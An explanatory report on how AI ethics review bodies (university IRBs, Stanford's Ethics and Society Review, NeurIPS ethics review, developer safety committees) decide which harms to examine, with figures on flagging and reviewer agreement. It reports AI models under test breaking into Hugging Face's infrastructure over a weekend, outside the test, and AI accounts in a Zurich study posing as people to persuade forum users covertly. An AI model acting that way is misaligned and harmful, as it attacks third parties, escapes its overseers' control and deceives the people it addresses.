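# How ethics review bodies set priorities among AI harms, and what their choices cost

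## What AI ethics review bodies are and what they decide

An ethics review body is a standing group that examines AI research, products or models for possible harm, and that can advise on a project, delay it, attach conditions to it or stop it. Universities, scientific conferences, technology companies and the developers of the largest AI models all run such bodies. They look for quite different problems. A university committee may consider whether volunteers in an experiment will understand a consent form, while a committee at an AI developer tries to establish whether a new model could break into well-defended computer systems. None of them has time to examine everything that might go wrong. A body's agenda is the set of harms and cases it spends its time on.

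### Five kinds of body

| Body | Who refers a case | When | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| University institutional review board (IRB) | Researchers, who must apply | Before they collect data | Approve, require changes, refuse, or later suspend |
| University panel on social effects | A funding programme | Before it releases the grant | Comment, ask for commitments, recommend against funding |
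| Conference ethics review | Reviewers who notice a problem in a paper | After the research is finished | Advise the conference to reject a paper or require changes |
| Company ethics board or product-review office | Executives or product teams, often by choice | Varies, often before launch | Usually advise, sometimes block |
| Developer's safety committee | Staff who test models, or an incident | During training and before each wider use | Recommend safeguards or a halt |

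The IRB, the US committee that approves research on human subjects, has the firmest powers of the five. Most other countries call it a research ethics committee. Federal regulations in eCFR, the US government's online code, require an IRB to have at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. Members may not take part in reviewing a project in which they have a conflicting interest. A study needs a majority vote of the members present, unless it goes through a fast track for low-risk work. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot authorize one that the board has not approved.

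Most AI research never reaches an IRB. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that the board at their own university, Stanford, does not count a study of an algorithm as human-subjects research, and federal rules direct IRBs not to consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. Stanford responded by creating a panel on social effects, the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which The Stanford Daily dates to 2020. A large AI grant programme withholds funds until researchers have been through the review. Faculty from fields as varied as anthropology and management science read each proposal for risks to society, to groups within it and to the world.

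In their first year, the panellists reviewed 41 proposals, sent 16 back for at least one more round, and eventually supported all 41, although they could have recommended against funding. It is harder to tell whether the conversations changed much. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had some influence on their project's design, but only 23 of 35 answered, and a few had applied to the programme because it included an ethics review.

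Conference review comes much later in a project. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the rules of NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, with those of IRBs and research funders. The NeurIPS requirement covered future consequences as well as harm done during the research, but it applied only once the work was complete, too late to undo the experiment. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, and the conference can then reject it or require changes, such as removing a problematic dataset.

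Company boards are the hardest to generalize about because each company writes its own rules. Google DeepMind, for instance, has a council that recommends whether a model should go ahead and on what terms. Microsoft's research arm set up an ethics programme in 2013 that considers communities as well as individuals, a breadth that Bernstein and colleagues call rare. They criticize voluntary checklists and product reviews because only teams that come forward get reviewed.

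A safety committee is a group inside an AI developer that judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and what the developer must do if it has. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, which the company's *Preparedness Framework* describes as an internal group of company leaders who recommend safeguards. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its work. Federal rules require a university's IRB to include an outsider and exclude anyone with a conflicting interest, whereas OpenAI's advisers are senior people at the company whose models they judge.

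### Present harms, catastrophic risks and two meanings of autonomy

A present social harm is one that AI systems already do to people or groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or exploitative labour. Bernstein and colleagues cite gender-recognition software that is especially inaccurate for women with dark skin, systems that deny loans, bail or housing to Black people while working as their makers intended, and the often underpaid contractors who produce the data. A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties. Fortune (2025) reported that the dangers covered by OpenAI's revised 2025 framework included models that help people make biological weapons, models that help hackers, and models that improve themselves and escape human control. Much of the disagreement over priorities arises because auditors can measure a system's error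 rate today but cannot count the victims of an attack that has not happened.

"Autonomy" causes trouble because people use it for two unrelated worries. One is loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction in ways people cannot readily correct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally, including an unreleased one, had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the system had worked independently over a weekend, trying one line of attack after another. The example is imperfect because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks for the test, and because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so people did regain control. But the models were acting on a real company, well outside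 the test.

The other worry is personal autonomy, people's ability to form and act on their own judgements, which manipulation or dependence can weaken. The Belmont Report of 1979, reprinted in the US health department's *Read the Belmont Report*, described an autonomous person as someone who can deliberate about personal goals and act on that deliberation. It said that withholding information such a person needs for a considered judgement, without a compelling reason, shows a lack of respect. A familiar case is the "emotional contagion" study, in which researchers altered what Facebook users saw in their news feeds to learn whether moods spread. Prunkl and colleagues recall that pressure from the research community led the journal to add an expression of concern.

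A mandate that lists "autonomy" without explanation could refer to a program that escapes human control or to a lonely user who has become dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, avoids this ambiguity by giving "harmful manipulation" and "loss of control" separate risk tiers, alongside those for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

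Many harms belong to more than one class. The Hugging Face breach had a real victim, involved models acting outside human direction, and showed a hacking ability that could do far more damage elsewhere. Manipulation is a present social harm when it targets one customer, but it might be something much bigger when it targets a whole electorate. Dual use, the possibility that work done for a good purpose is turned to a harmful one, often moves a project from one class into the other. One Stanford team wanted to build models that read satellite and similar images for sustainability research. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states could use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that the added risk was minor because those states already had the resources to gather better data. The panellists were not quite satisfied, because this argument assumed that malicious users would find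 other datasets more attractive. Whether the project poses a privacy problem or a step towards lasting repression depends on who gets hold of the models, which no reviewer can know at the proposal stage.

### How these bodies came about

The rules for human subjects are the oldest part of ethics review. The US National Research Act of 1974 created a commission to set out principles for research on people. Its Belmont Report, issued on 18 April 1979, set out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Bernstein and colleagues describe the report as a reaction to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. It addressed biomedical and behavioural research, where researchers can usually ask somebody for consent.

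Technology companies set up their own boards in the late 2010s, with mixed results. Google announced an outside advisory council in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after protests over two of its members. In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work. Stanford's panel started the same year. In 2023, developers of the largest models began publishing risk frameworks, which tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published one in September and OpenAI in December.

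Events in 2026 put those frameworks under strain. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason for the tighter safeguards, early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that designation, the first for any of the company's models. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

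According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed one safety review before it could move from research to use by employees and another before public release, and the company was holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Review at OpenAI had therefore moved from the point of release back into training, a very different arrangement from the one at NeurIPS. Most of this, however, is OpenAI's own account. Outside evaluators had worked with the company for years, and some had investigated the Hugging Face breach, but the access it now promised was meant to go deeper. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that four independent evaluators would get access to the company's models and internal systems. That same week, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

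### Why a review body has to choose

On Stanford's panel, at least two members read each proposal, so the 35 smaller grants alone required at least 70 readings. About fifteen professors did this alongside their other work, and the chairs reserved the joint meeting for the proposals that had worried readers most. A conference with thousands of submissions cannot review each one even this closely, and the NeurIPS ethics advisers saw 13 papers in 2020.

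Every review body practises triage, sorting cases by how much scrutiny each will get. IRBs have done this for decades. The chair or one experienced member can review certain kinds of study alone if they carry no more than minimal risk. Under the rules in eCFR, this reviewer may approve a study or require changes, but only the full board may refuse it. This leaves the board more time for the studies it might refuse.

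More staff would help, but a panel would still have to choose. With twice the hours, it would have to decide whether to review twice as many proposals or spend twice as long on each, and whether its next member should know about labour law or viruses.

The default determines what happens to a case that nobody examines. Stanford's panel must finish its review before researchers receive funding, so a slow panel delays their work. Where review starts only when someone raises a flag, unflagged work goes ahead. Suppose a conference reviewer fails to notice that a paper's authors collected their data without consent. The paper is published, and the result for the people in the dataset is the same as if a committee had considered the matter and approved it. In that sense, leaving a harm unexamined is also a decision, but it produces no minutes or reasons to criticise, and the people responsible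 seldom have to defend it.

### From mandate to decision

Ruling on a possible harm involves four steps. First, a written mandate defines which harms and projects a review body may consider. Referral then brings a case to the reviewers through an application, a flag or a worrying test result. The reviewers use criteria to rank the case against others. Finally, someone decides whether to approve the work, delay it, attach conditions or stop it. The reviewers may not have the authority to make that decision themselves.

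Bernstein and colleagues describe how an ethics panel reviewed a Stanford project on sensing stress at work. The grant programme automatically sent the panel every proposal it wanted to fund. The panel's mandate covered risks to society, so it could ask what employers would do with such a sensor, a question outside an IRB's remit. Each panellist scored their concern from 1 to 5 and commented on the researchers' plans for reducing the risk. The researchers had mentioned oppressive employers and repressive governments but offered little beyond a promise to take privacy seriously, so the panel asked for specific design features. Their next answer covered data protection but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. They eventually agreed to explain the privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel found that proportionate and recommended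 the grant, though the funding programme had the final say. A passage in a journal article may not restrain an employer who buys the finished sensor.

The same steps look different at a developer. Nobody disputed that the Hugging Face breach fell within OpenAI's mandate, and OpenAI itself undertook to refer the case to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee once an internal review was complete. People disagreed about the criteria. Johnson and a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune that on their reading of the framework the models had already reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

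That dispute was possible because the case had reached the stage where the body applies its criteria, and outsiders could read those criteria. People have much less to argue about when a harm drops out earlier. If the mandate excludes it, nobody refers the case, no panellist scores it, and the body's records don't show that anything is missing.

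## How a board's mandate includes or excludes a harm

Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, an IRB that weighs the risks of a study should leave out the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. That leaves the risks to the people taking part. When it weighs benefits, the board may count both the benefits to those people and the importance of the knowledge that the study is likely to produce. It can therefore count the knowledge a face-recognition project is likely to produce as a benefit, without considering what a police force might later do with the software.

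A limit like this has a sensible basis. If a committee could refuse a study because of where its findings might lead, it would have a say in which questions scholars may ask, and its members are not obviously good at forecasting politics. The limit suits medical and psychological experiments, where volunteers face most of the danger, but in AI research the danger often falls on people who never meet the researchers.

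### How an AI project ends up outside the rules

Suppose a university team wants to use public court records to predict which tenants will fall behind on their rent. Four questions determine whether an IRB will consider the harm this might do.

1. Does the regulation apply? It covers research on people that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A property company that paid for the same work with its own money would usually fall outside it.
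2. Is there a human subject? The researchers must be studying a living individual, either by interacting with or intervening in the life of that person, or by using identifiable private information. Court records open to everybody are hardly private.
3. Is the work exempt? Even where data about people do count, researchers need no ordinary IRB review if the data are publicly available. The same goes if they record the data so that nobody can readily identify the individuals, and do not contact or re-identify them.
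4. Which harms may the board weigh? If the team also ran an experiment on thirty tenants, it would have human subjects, and the board could ask about their consent and privacy. The thousands of applicants whom landlords might later turn away would still be a long-range effect.

If the rent model were replaced with one that proposes toxic molecules and is trained on a chemistry database, the data would include no people, so the project would be excluded at the second question. If the team ran an experiment on chemists to see how well the model helped them, an IRB would consider the risks to the chemists but not to anyone they might later poison. IRBs leave out discrimination after deployment and catastrophic misuse for the same reason, and neither is excluded to make room for the other.

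A board's mandate can also exclude the underpaid contractors who label training data. Researchers interact with them, but a human subject is someone *about* whom researchers obtain information. Read literally, that definition leaves out a person who labels photographs of traffic lights, because the information they supply is about the traffic lights.

These boundaries can change. Bernstein and colleagues describe the exclusion of societal harm as how most university IRBs currently interpret the rules, and mention proposals to broaden the definition of "human subject". Under the federal regulation (eCFR), a department head may extend the requirements to kinds of research they do not otherwise cover. Departments must also re-examine what counts as identifiable private information at least every four years. If new software makes it easy to re-identify people in anonymous records, some projects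 that are exempt today could need review. Boards still could not consider those projects' long-range effects unless the government also changed the provision that excludes them.

### Stanford ties a wider mandate to grant money

The founders of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review chose funding as their leverage over researchers, since nearly all researchers want grants. Applicants write a statement that covers three levels of risk: to the society the project is aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the world. The second level matters because marginalized people may bear more of the risk, and the third includes countries that the project does not target but might affect.

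Applicants then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The instructions tell them to imagine someone else building on the work, or a company outside their control copying it, which is close to what an IRB should not consider. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part after early applicants kept naming a danger and then arguing it was unlikely.

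One of the panellists who read a proposal usually knows the broad field, and another brings a different perspective. Proposals are scored for concern from 1 to 5, and the chairs bring those with the highest scores to the joint meeting, where the panel decides which teams may proceed and which must respond. The first comments are anonymous, and a chair handles later exchanges, partly to avoid damaging relations between colleagues.

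One of the larger grants was for AI tutors, which the team planned to test online and in schools. The panellists asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers and whether the data would represent students from different backgrounds. They also noticed that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged for a long time might learn to concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep, and neglect the poorer ones who more often drop out. The researchers promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups and work with experts in educational equity. An IRB could have protected the children in the trial, but it could have done much less for children who used the finished product years later.

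In its first year, the panel sent back 16 of the 41 proposals, including all six large ones and ten of the 35 small "seed" proposals, and it sent three back more than once. It refused none, which is hard to interpret. The panellists may have negotiated adequate safeguards every time, as they aimed to do. But at least one of them wanted to veto several projects, so a panel that saw its job differently might have refused some of the same proposals. Bernstein and colleagues worry that too lenient a review would turn the process into "ethicswashing", a show of ethics that changes nothing.

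### What the panel looked for in its first year

A broad mandate does not tell us which harms a panel will spend its time on. For the seed grants, Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns in the researchers' statements and in the panellists' responses into 14 themes. A second person coded a sample and agreed closely with the first. The more common themes were these:

| Concern | Proposals where researchers raised it (of 35) | Proposals where panellists raised it (of 35) |
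|---|---|---|
| Representativeness of data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected and diverse people in the design | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harms to society, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to subgroups | 7 | 11 |

The panellists' column mainly records issues that the researchers had left out, so the two columns are not rival rankings of importance. If a team had already discussed gaps in its dataset, the panellists had less reason to bring them up. They raised something new on 26 of the 35 projects. The gap on subgroups, 7 against 11, therefore suggests that researchers often overlooked who in particular might be hurt, even when they had thought about whether their data were balanced. It doesn't show that the panel considered subgroups more important than representativeness.

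The second row shows that researchers wrote about consent and participant safety even though they were supposed to leave these to the IRB, and some panellists did the same. People seem to have addressed the issues they already knew how to discuss. Of the sixteen researchers interviewed, only three mentioned ethical issues beyond an IRB's scope when asked about the research ethics they dealt with.

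The mandate had room for catastrophic risk, since "the world" was one of the three levels, yet none of the 14 themes was mass casualties or loss of control. Such a concern would have had to go under dual use, harms to society or "other". Bernstein and colleagues illustrate dual use with mass surveillance by an authoritarian government, which is grave but rather different from an engineered pandemic. Most of these projects probably posed no danger on that scale, which could explain the absence. The panel may also have missed such dangers, since the interests listed for it include race, gender, medical ethics and robotics, but not biological weapons or computer security. The figures can't separate these two explanations, and Bernstein and colleagues accept that panellists may be more alert to some issues than to others.

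The second year's instructions included a list of the panel's most common concerns, a reasonable addition since applicants had asked for more guidance. But a team that consults the list will tend to find the harms that the previous year's panel found, so an agenda could become settled without anyone deciding that it should.

### Did the review change the research?

In the survey, 58% of respondents said the review process had influenced their project's design. This is the best evidence that the process had an effect, but it is not very strong. The 23 respondents were judging their own conduct, and nobody had measured their habits beforehand for comparison. Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed only seed grant recipients, so the results leave out the six large projects, all of which went through further rounds of review.

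The interviews were a harder test because researchers had to say what had changed. Four named a specific change. One engineering team was considering making privacy the main question of its research on buildings rather than a side issue. Six more were at an early stage and expected some influence later. Another said the panel's comments might have mattered, but they concerned data the team had already collected. In that case, even a review before funding came too late, although it was still much earlier than a conference's check on a finished paper.

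A researcher in medicine wanted the panel to "tell us how big the issues really are". This person thought it was easy to name a concern but hard to decide whether the benefits outweighed it. An engineer similarly complained that the comments gave no real sense of how serious the panel thought a problem was. The panel had a rough answer in its concern scores, but the researchers never saw them. They could not have learned from a single score for a whole project whether to worry more about surveillance or about job losses, but they could have seen roughly how concerned the panel was overall.

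Researchers broadly agreed that the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. The doubts came mostly from engineers. One feared that funders would add a score for social good to the score for scientific merit, and another thought that ethical worries about an outcome could make the research more important to do. A third researcher, in medicine, pointed out that an IRB faces serious consequences if it approves studies that turn out badly, whereas this panel would not, and wondered how much authority the panel should have.

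Stanford has kept the review going. *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) drew on five years of requiring the review for the university's AI grants, and urged the National Science Foundation, a large US research funder, to build similar reflection into its own grantmaking. Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025), still required a one-page ethics statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria, next to novelty and intellectual merit. This may only formalise existing practice, since the programme had always received the panel's advice before making a final decision. Still, it is close to what the engineer feared. The call gave no weights, so an applicant could not tell how much scientific merit would offset the panel's concerns.

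### A mandate written around catastrophe

By contrast, US oversight of dual-use life-science research covers work on viruses, bacteria and other biological agents that could do enormous damage if someone misused them or let them escape. The version the government adopted in 2024 had two categories, according to the medical research agency NIH. One was "dual use research of concern", which covered work with a long list of dangerous agents and toxins, and the other was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

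*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has replaced that version. The White House approved it on 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later. The central term is now "dangerous gain-of-function research". To meet the definition, a project must involve a biological agent, must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and must be able to cause significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it can infect and bringing back an extinct agent. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition.

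A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could potentially lead to one of those outcomes. An agency may fund it, but only after several people have examined it:

- The lead researcher decides whether a proposal might fall into either category, and confirms the decision in writing.
- If it might, the researcher and a university committee of at least five life-science experts analyse its risks and benefits. They later write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks if an agency is considering the project.
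- A single independent body for the whole government reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
- The funding agency makes the decision.

The university committee must examine possible negative consequences for society, while the IRB at the same university should not consider them. A biology professor could take the same experiment to both committees.

The Stanford panel saw every proposal that the programme wanted to fund, but the new independent body depends at first on researchers recognizing a danger in their own work. To guard against self-serving answers, the funding agency checks the researchers' statements, and each year the independent body may audit up to a quarter of those that report no danger. A researcher who fails to recognize and report dangerous work that nobody anticipated can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science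 money for up to five years.

Mondaq's legal summary *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) identifies the move away from lists of named agents as the most important change in approach. A list is easy to apply, but it misses dangerous experiments on organisms that nobody thought to include. A test based on outcomes can catch those experiments, but only if people agree on what counts as a "substantial" risk. The policy now bans research that poses such a risk and requires a review when the risk is only potential.

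Scientists who disagree about much else dislike the policy's wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight. He warned that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said the intention was to chill all infectious disease research.

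In early October 2026, an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous work was still in effect, pending detailed agency guidance and a review system. The U.S. Government policy gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, until mid-January 2027, though Mondaq reports 120 days, until mid-November. According to Huxiu, the suspension is holding up 40 projects that the government paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If those projects are as harmless as the critics believe, a rule meant to prevent a future catastrophe is delaying research on a disease that kills people now.

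The mandate also has a gap where biology meets AI. Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, is prohibited only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent, even if a computer designed it. A university may still have to screen the software project, because bioinformatics counts as life-science research, but would then normally let it proceed. The toxic-molecule project involved no human subjects, and the rules for dangerous biology might not stop it either. At Stanford, a panel might ask about the model if the team applied for a grant that the panel reviews. The White House has promised an interagency group to monitor the area, but not to review projects.

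This system would also not detect that a diagnostic model works badly for Black patients, because it wasn't designed to do so. A narrow mandate lets a committee recruit the right experts and ask detailed questions, but another committee has to review any harms outside that mandate.

### When the harm is inside the mandate but the board can only advise

Sometimes a committee does recognise the harm. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its members. Over several months, accounts run by AI had posted more than 1,700 comments. Some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used software to guess a member's age, gender, politics and other traits from past posts,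 and tailored the argument to that person. The members had not consented and did not know they were debating a machine.

People can't make a considered judgement about an argument when someone has invented the speaker and hidden the purpose, so this is a matter of personal autonomy in the Belmont Report's sense. A research ethics committee in the university's arts and social sciences faculty had reviewed the plan a year earlier. The university said afterwards that the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling participants, although the forum required people to disclose AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have spoiled the experiment, that they had checked every comment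 for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

The university said the committee could only make recommendations and the researchers were responsible for the project. The moderators said the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without going back to the committee. After the protests, the lead researcher received a formal warning, the team decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments began. These are real changes, but the committee's reviews will remain advisory unless the university also lets it refuse a study.

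A federally funded team in the United States would have faced a stronger board. Under the rules in eCFR, manipulating a person's environment for research makes that person a human subject, and the exemption for harmless behavioural experiments applies only to people who have agreed in advance. An IRB can waive consent in some circumstances, so it might have approved the study. But it could also have refused, and the team would have had to report the switch to personalized arguments and wait for approval before making it. Even that board should have considered only the risks to the forum's members, and not long-range effects such as how a political campaign might use a tested method of covert persuasion on millions of voters.

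## How conference papers are flagged for ethics review

The Zurich researchers decided not to publish. If they had sent a paper to a conference, a reviewer could have objected to the experiment, but only after it was over. Reviewers still have some influence over how authors describe and release their work, because authors care a great deal about having their papers accepted.

### A paper's route through NeurIPS in 2026

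Take a paper on copying a person's voice from a few seconds of audio, using a model trained on recordings from the internet. The reviewers who judge its technical quality also answer a question about ethics. Under the *Main Track Handbook* from NeurIPS (2026), they can tick a box for no concerns or very minor ones, or another for a clear major concern on which they need no advice. If they want an expert's opinion, they flag the paper by ticking one or more of eight areas:

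- improper research involving human subjects
- data privacy, copyright and consent
- data quality and representativeness
- safety and security
- discrimination, bias and unfairness
- deception and harassment
- environmental impact
- human rights, including surveillance

A reviewer of the voice paper might tick consent, because nobody asked the speakers, and deception, because a fraudster could imitate somebody's daughter. The reviewer should not lower the paper's score yet. A flag means the problem would justify rejection if it were real, and the ethics review determines whether it is. The area chair, who leads the discussion of a paper and drafts the decision, can also flag a paper that the reviewers did not.

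Ethics reviewers then join the paper's committee. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to read up to five papers each, with a main review period from 6 to 20 July and an emergency period until 13 August. The ethics reviewers comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. For the voice paper, they might suggest releasing the model only to people who accept conditions on its use. The authors can reply, and the area chair and ordinary reviewers consider the exchange as part of their overall assessment.

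The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper. The program chairs, who run the whole process, may reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases, however good the science is. The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and authors whose papers are accepted decide whether to publish their ethics reviews, so outsiders often can't tell what the ethics reviewers asked for.

NeurIPS tells reviewers to take clear concerns straight to the area chair rather than send them to ethics review. The handbook's examples are a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which breaks the conference's rules, and a paper that fails to discuss dual use. If the discussion of dual use is missing, the reviewer has to judge whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper. Keeping clear cases out of ethics review is sensible, since it saves the experts for uncertain ones. But it leaves some clear cases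 of possible misuse to people whose expertise is technical, and the number of ethics reviews will be lower than the number of times reviewers saw a problem.

### Where catastrophic risk fits on the form

Neither the eight areas nor the NeurIPS *Code of Ethics* mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control by name. The code's entry on safety covers foreseeable ways a technology could injure or kill people, including through misuse, and its entry on security covers vulnerabilities and serious accidents. These entries set no upper limit on the number of victims, so a reviewer could tick "safety and security" for a model that helps people design a pathogen, or for a training method that makes a system harder to switch off.

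The mandate covers these harms, but the form does little to prompt reviewers to consider them. Reviewers must also work out that these harms belong in the same box as an ordinary software flaw. Discrimination, by contrast, has its own box, and the code covers it twice, under "discrimination" and under "bias and fairness".

Older guidance came closer to addressing loss of control. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) included a principle called "Governable AI", under which people should be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The guidelines also covered possible damage to people's autonomy at work, which is a different concern from the autonomy of AI systems. They included an example of possible mass harm, the use of drug-discovery methods to design biochemical weapons, but oddly listed it under misuse that produces "contradictory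 results".

The guidelines also noted that most papers at the conference offer general methods, and that harm often emerges from the combined progress of many papers. A new checkbox would not remove this difficulty. A reviewer can see that a dataset contains few dark-skinned faces, but it is much harder to estimate how much a slightly faster training algorithm adds to the chance of a disaster several years later. Reviewers are therefore probably more likely to flag harms that leave evidence in the manuscript, even if they think other harms are more serious.

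### How often reviewers agreed

The most detailed evidence on flagging comes from 2021, the first year NeurIPS ran ethics review on a large scale. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. In 97% of those cases, only one reviewer raised the flag. The others had either noticed nothing or thought the issue too minor to mention. A lone flag isn't always a mistake, since one reviewer may know far more about privacy than the rest, but whether a paper was flagged could depend on a single person.

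An experiment that year gives a better measure. NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees to find out how consistent its decisions were. One set of committees flagged 23 of the papers and the other flagged 22, with only three papers in common. If both had flagged at random, the expected overlap would have been:

882 × (23/882) × (22/882) ≈ 0.6 papers

An overlap of three papers is about five times what chance would produce on average, and chance would produce three or more only about once in fifty tries. The reviewers were therefore responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13% of the time, and 39 of the 42 flagged papers were flagged by only one committee. These ratios are rough because they are based on only three shared papers. Still, the voice paper could easily go through ethics review with one set of readers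 and avoid it with another.

The specialists agreed more often once they were reviewing a specific paper. The percentages that Bengio and colleagues reported for papers with two ethics reviews imply that both experts saw no ethical issue in about 35%, both saw one in 39%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. If they had ticked the box at random but equally often, they would have disagreed on about half. They agreed less often on whether the authors had acknowledged the problem, disagreeing on about 35% of papers.

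The 35% of cases in which neither expert saw an issue look like false flags. Some reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked them or thought the results were badly presented. Others had reported plagiarism, which the form listed by mistake even though the program chairs were responsible for handling it.

Missed papers are harder to count. Late in the process, the program chairs searched the submissions for datasets that their creators had withdrawn and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices, and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but hadn't. This search would very likely have found the voice paper, but a keyword search can only find harms that someone has thought to look for.

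The conference made acceptance conditional on specified changes for only eight papers, all of which eventually got in. It rejected one other paper because the authors could not realistically have made the changes in time. The organizers at first left the separate datasets track out of ethics review. Reviewers later flagged ten papers on that track, and the conference rejected one partly on ethical grounds. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers on the corresponding track now have the same flag.

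Flagged papers fared worse overall. The conference accepted 16% of them, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29%, compared with 20%. The difference can't all be attributed to ethics review, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper is more likely both to flag it and to score it badly.

### Who was available to read the flagged papers

NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers before it knew which issues papers would be flagged for. Bengio and colleagues published the number of reviewers with expertise in each area alongside the number of papers flagged in that area. Some reviewers and papers are counted more than once.

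| Area in 2021 | Ethics reviewers with this expertise | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 92 | 34 |
| Potential applications and impact | 47 | 52 |
| Responsible research practice | 45 | 30 |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 43 | 22 |
| Privacy and security | 34 | 51 |
| Research integrity | 24 | 47 |
| Legal compliance | 13 | 28 |

Nearly nine in ten ethics reviewers knew about fairness, although it accounted for fewer flags than applications, privacy or research integrity. The fairness specialists probably spent most of their time on papers flagged for something else. Thirteen reviewers had legal expertise. If two of them read each of 28 papers, they would handle a little over four each, which is close to the average load that year. The conference may therefore have had enough legal experts, but they had no spare capacity.

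The pool of ethics reviewers could not put fairness at the top of the agenda alone, because the technical reviewers chose the cases, but it could influence what happened after a paper was flagged. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues examined the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021 and found that 90% dealt with at least one of the issues in the original flag. That figure is generous, because they counted a review as consistent whenever the flag gave no reason. Even so, the technical reviewer who flags a paper seems to determine much of what the ethics reviewers discuss.

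The organizers based the list of areas on the previous year's common problems and their own expectations. The list didn't mention weapons or control of AI systems, though a reviewer could have put either under "applications and impact". A specialist in biological weapons who saw the list would have had to guess whether the organizers wanted their expertise.

### Why the rise in fairness flags is smaller than it looks

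*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023) reports that reviewers flagged fairness concerns at nearly three times the previous year's rate. This is not reliable evidence of a changing agenda, because the published percentages divide the 2023 counts by 362, the number of main-track papers flagged in 2022. The correct total for 2023 is 395. The table below uses the correct totals, and a paper can appear in more than one row.

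| Area (main track) | 2022, of 362 flagged papers | 2023, of 395 flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 47 (13.0%) | 122 (30.9%) |
| Privacy and security | 63 (17.4%) | 91 (23.0%) |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 35 (9.7%) | 83 (21.0%) |
| Potential applications and impact | 47 (13.0%) | 76 (19.2%) |
| Research integrity | 56 (15.5%) | 63 (15.9%) |
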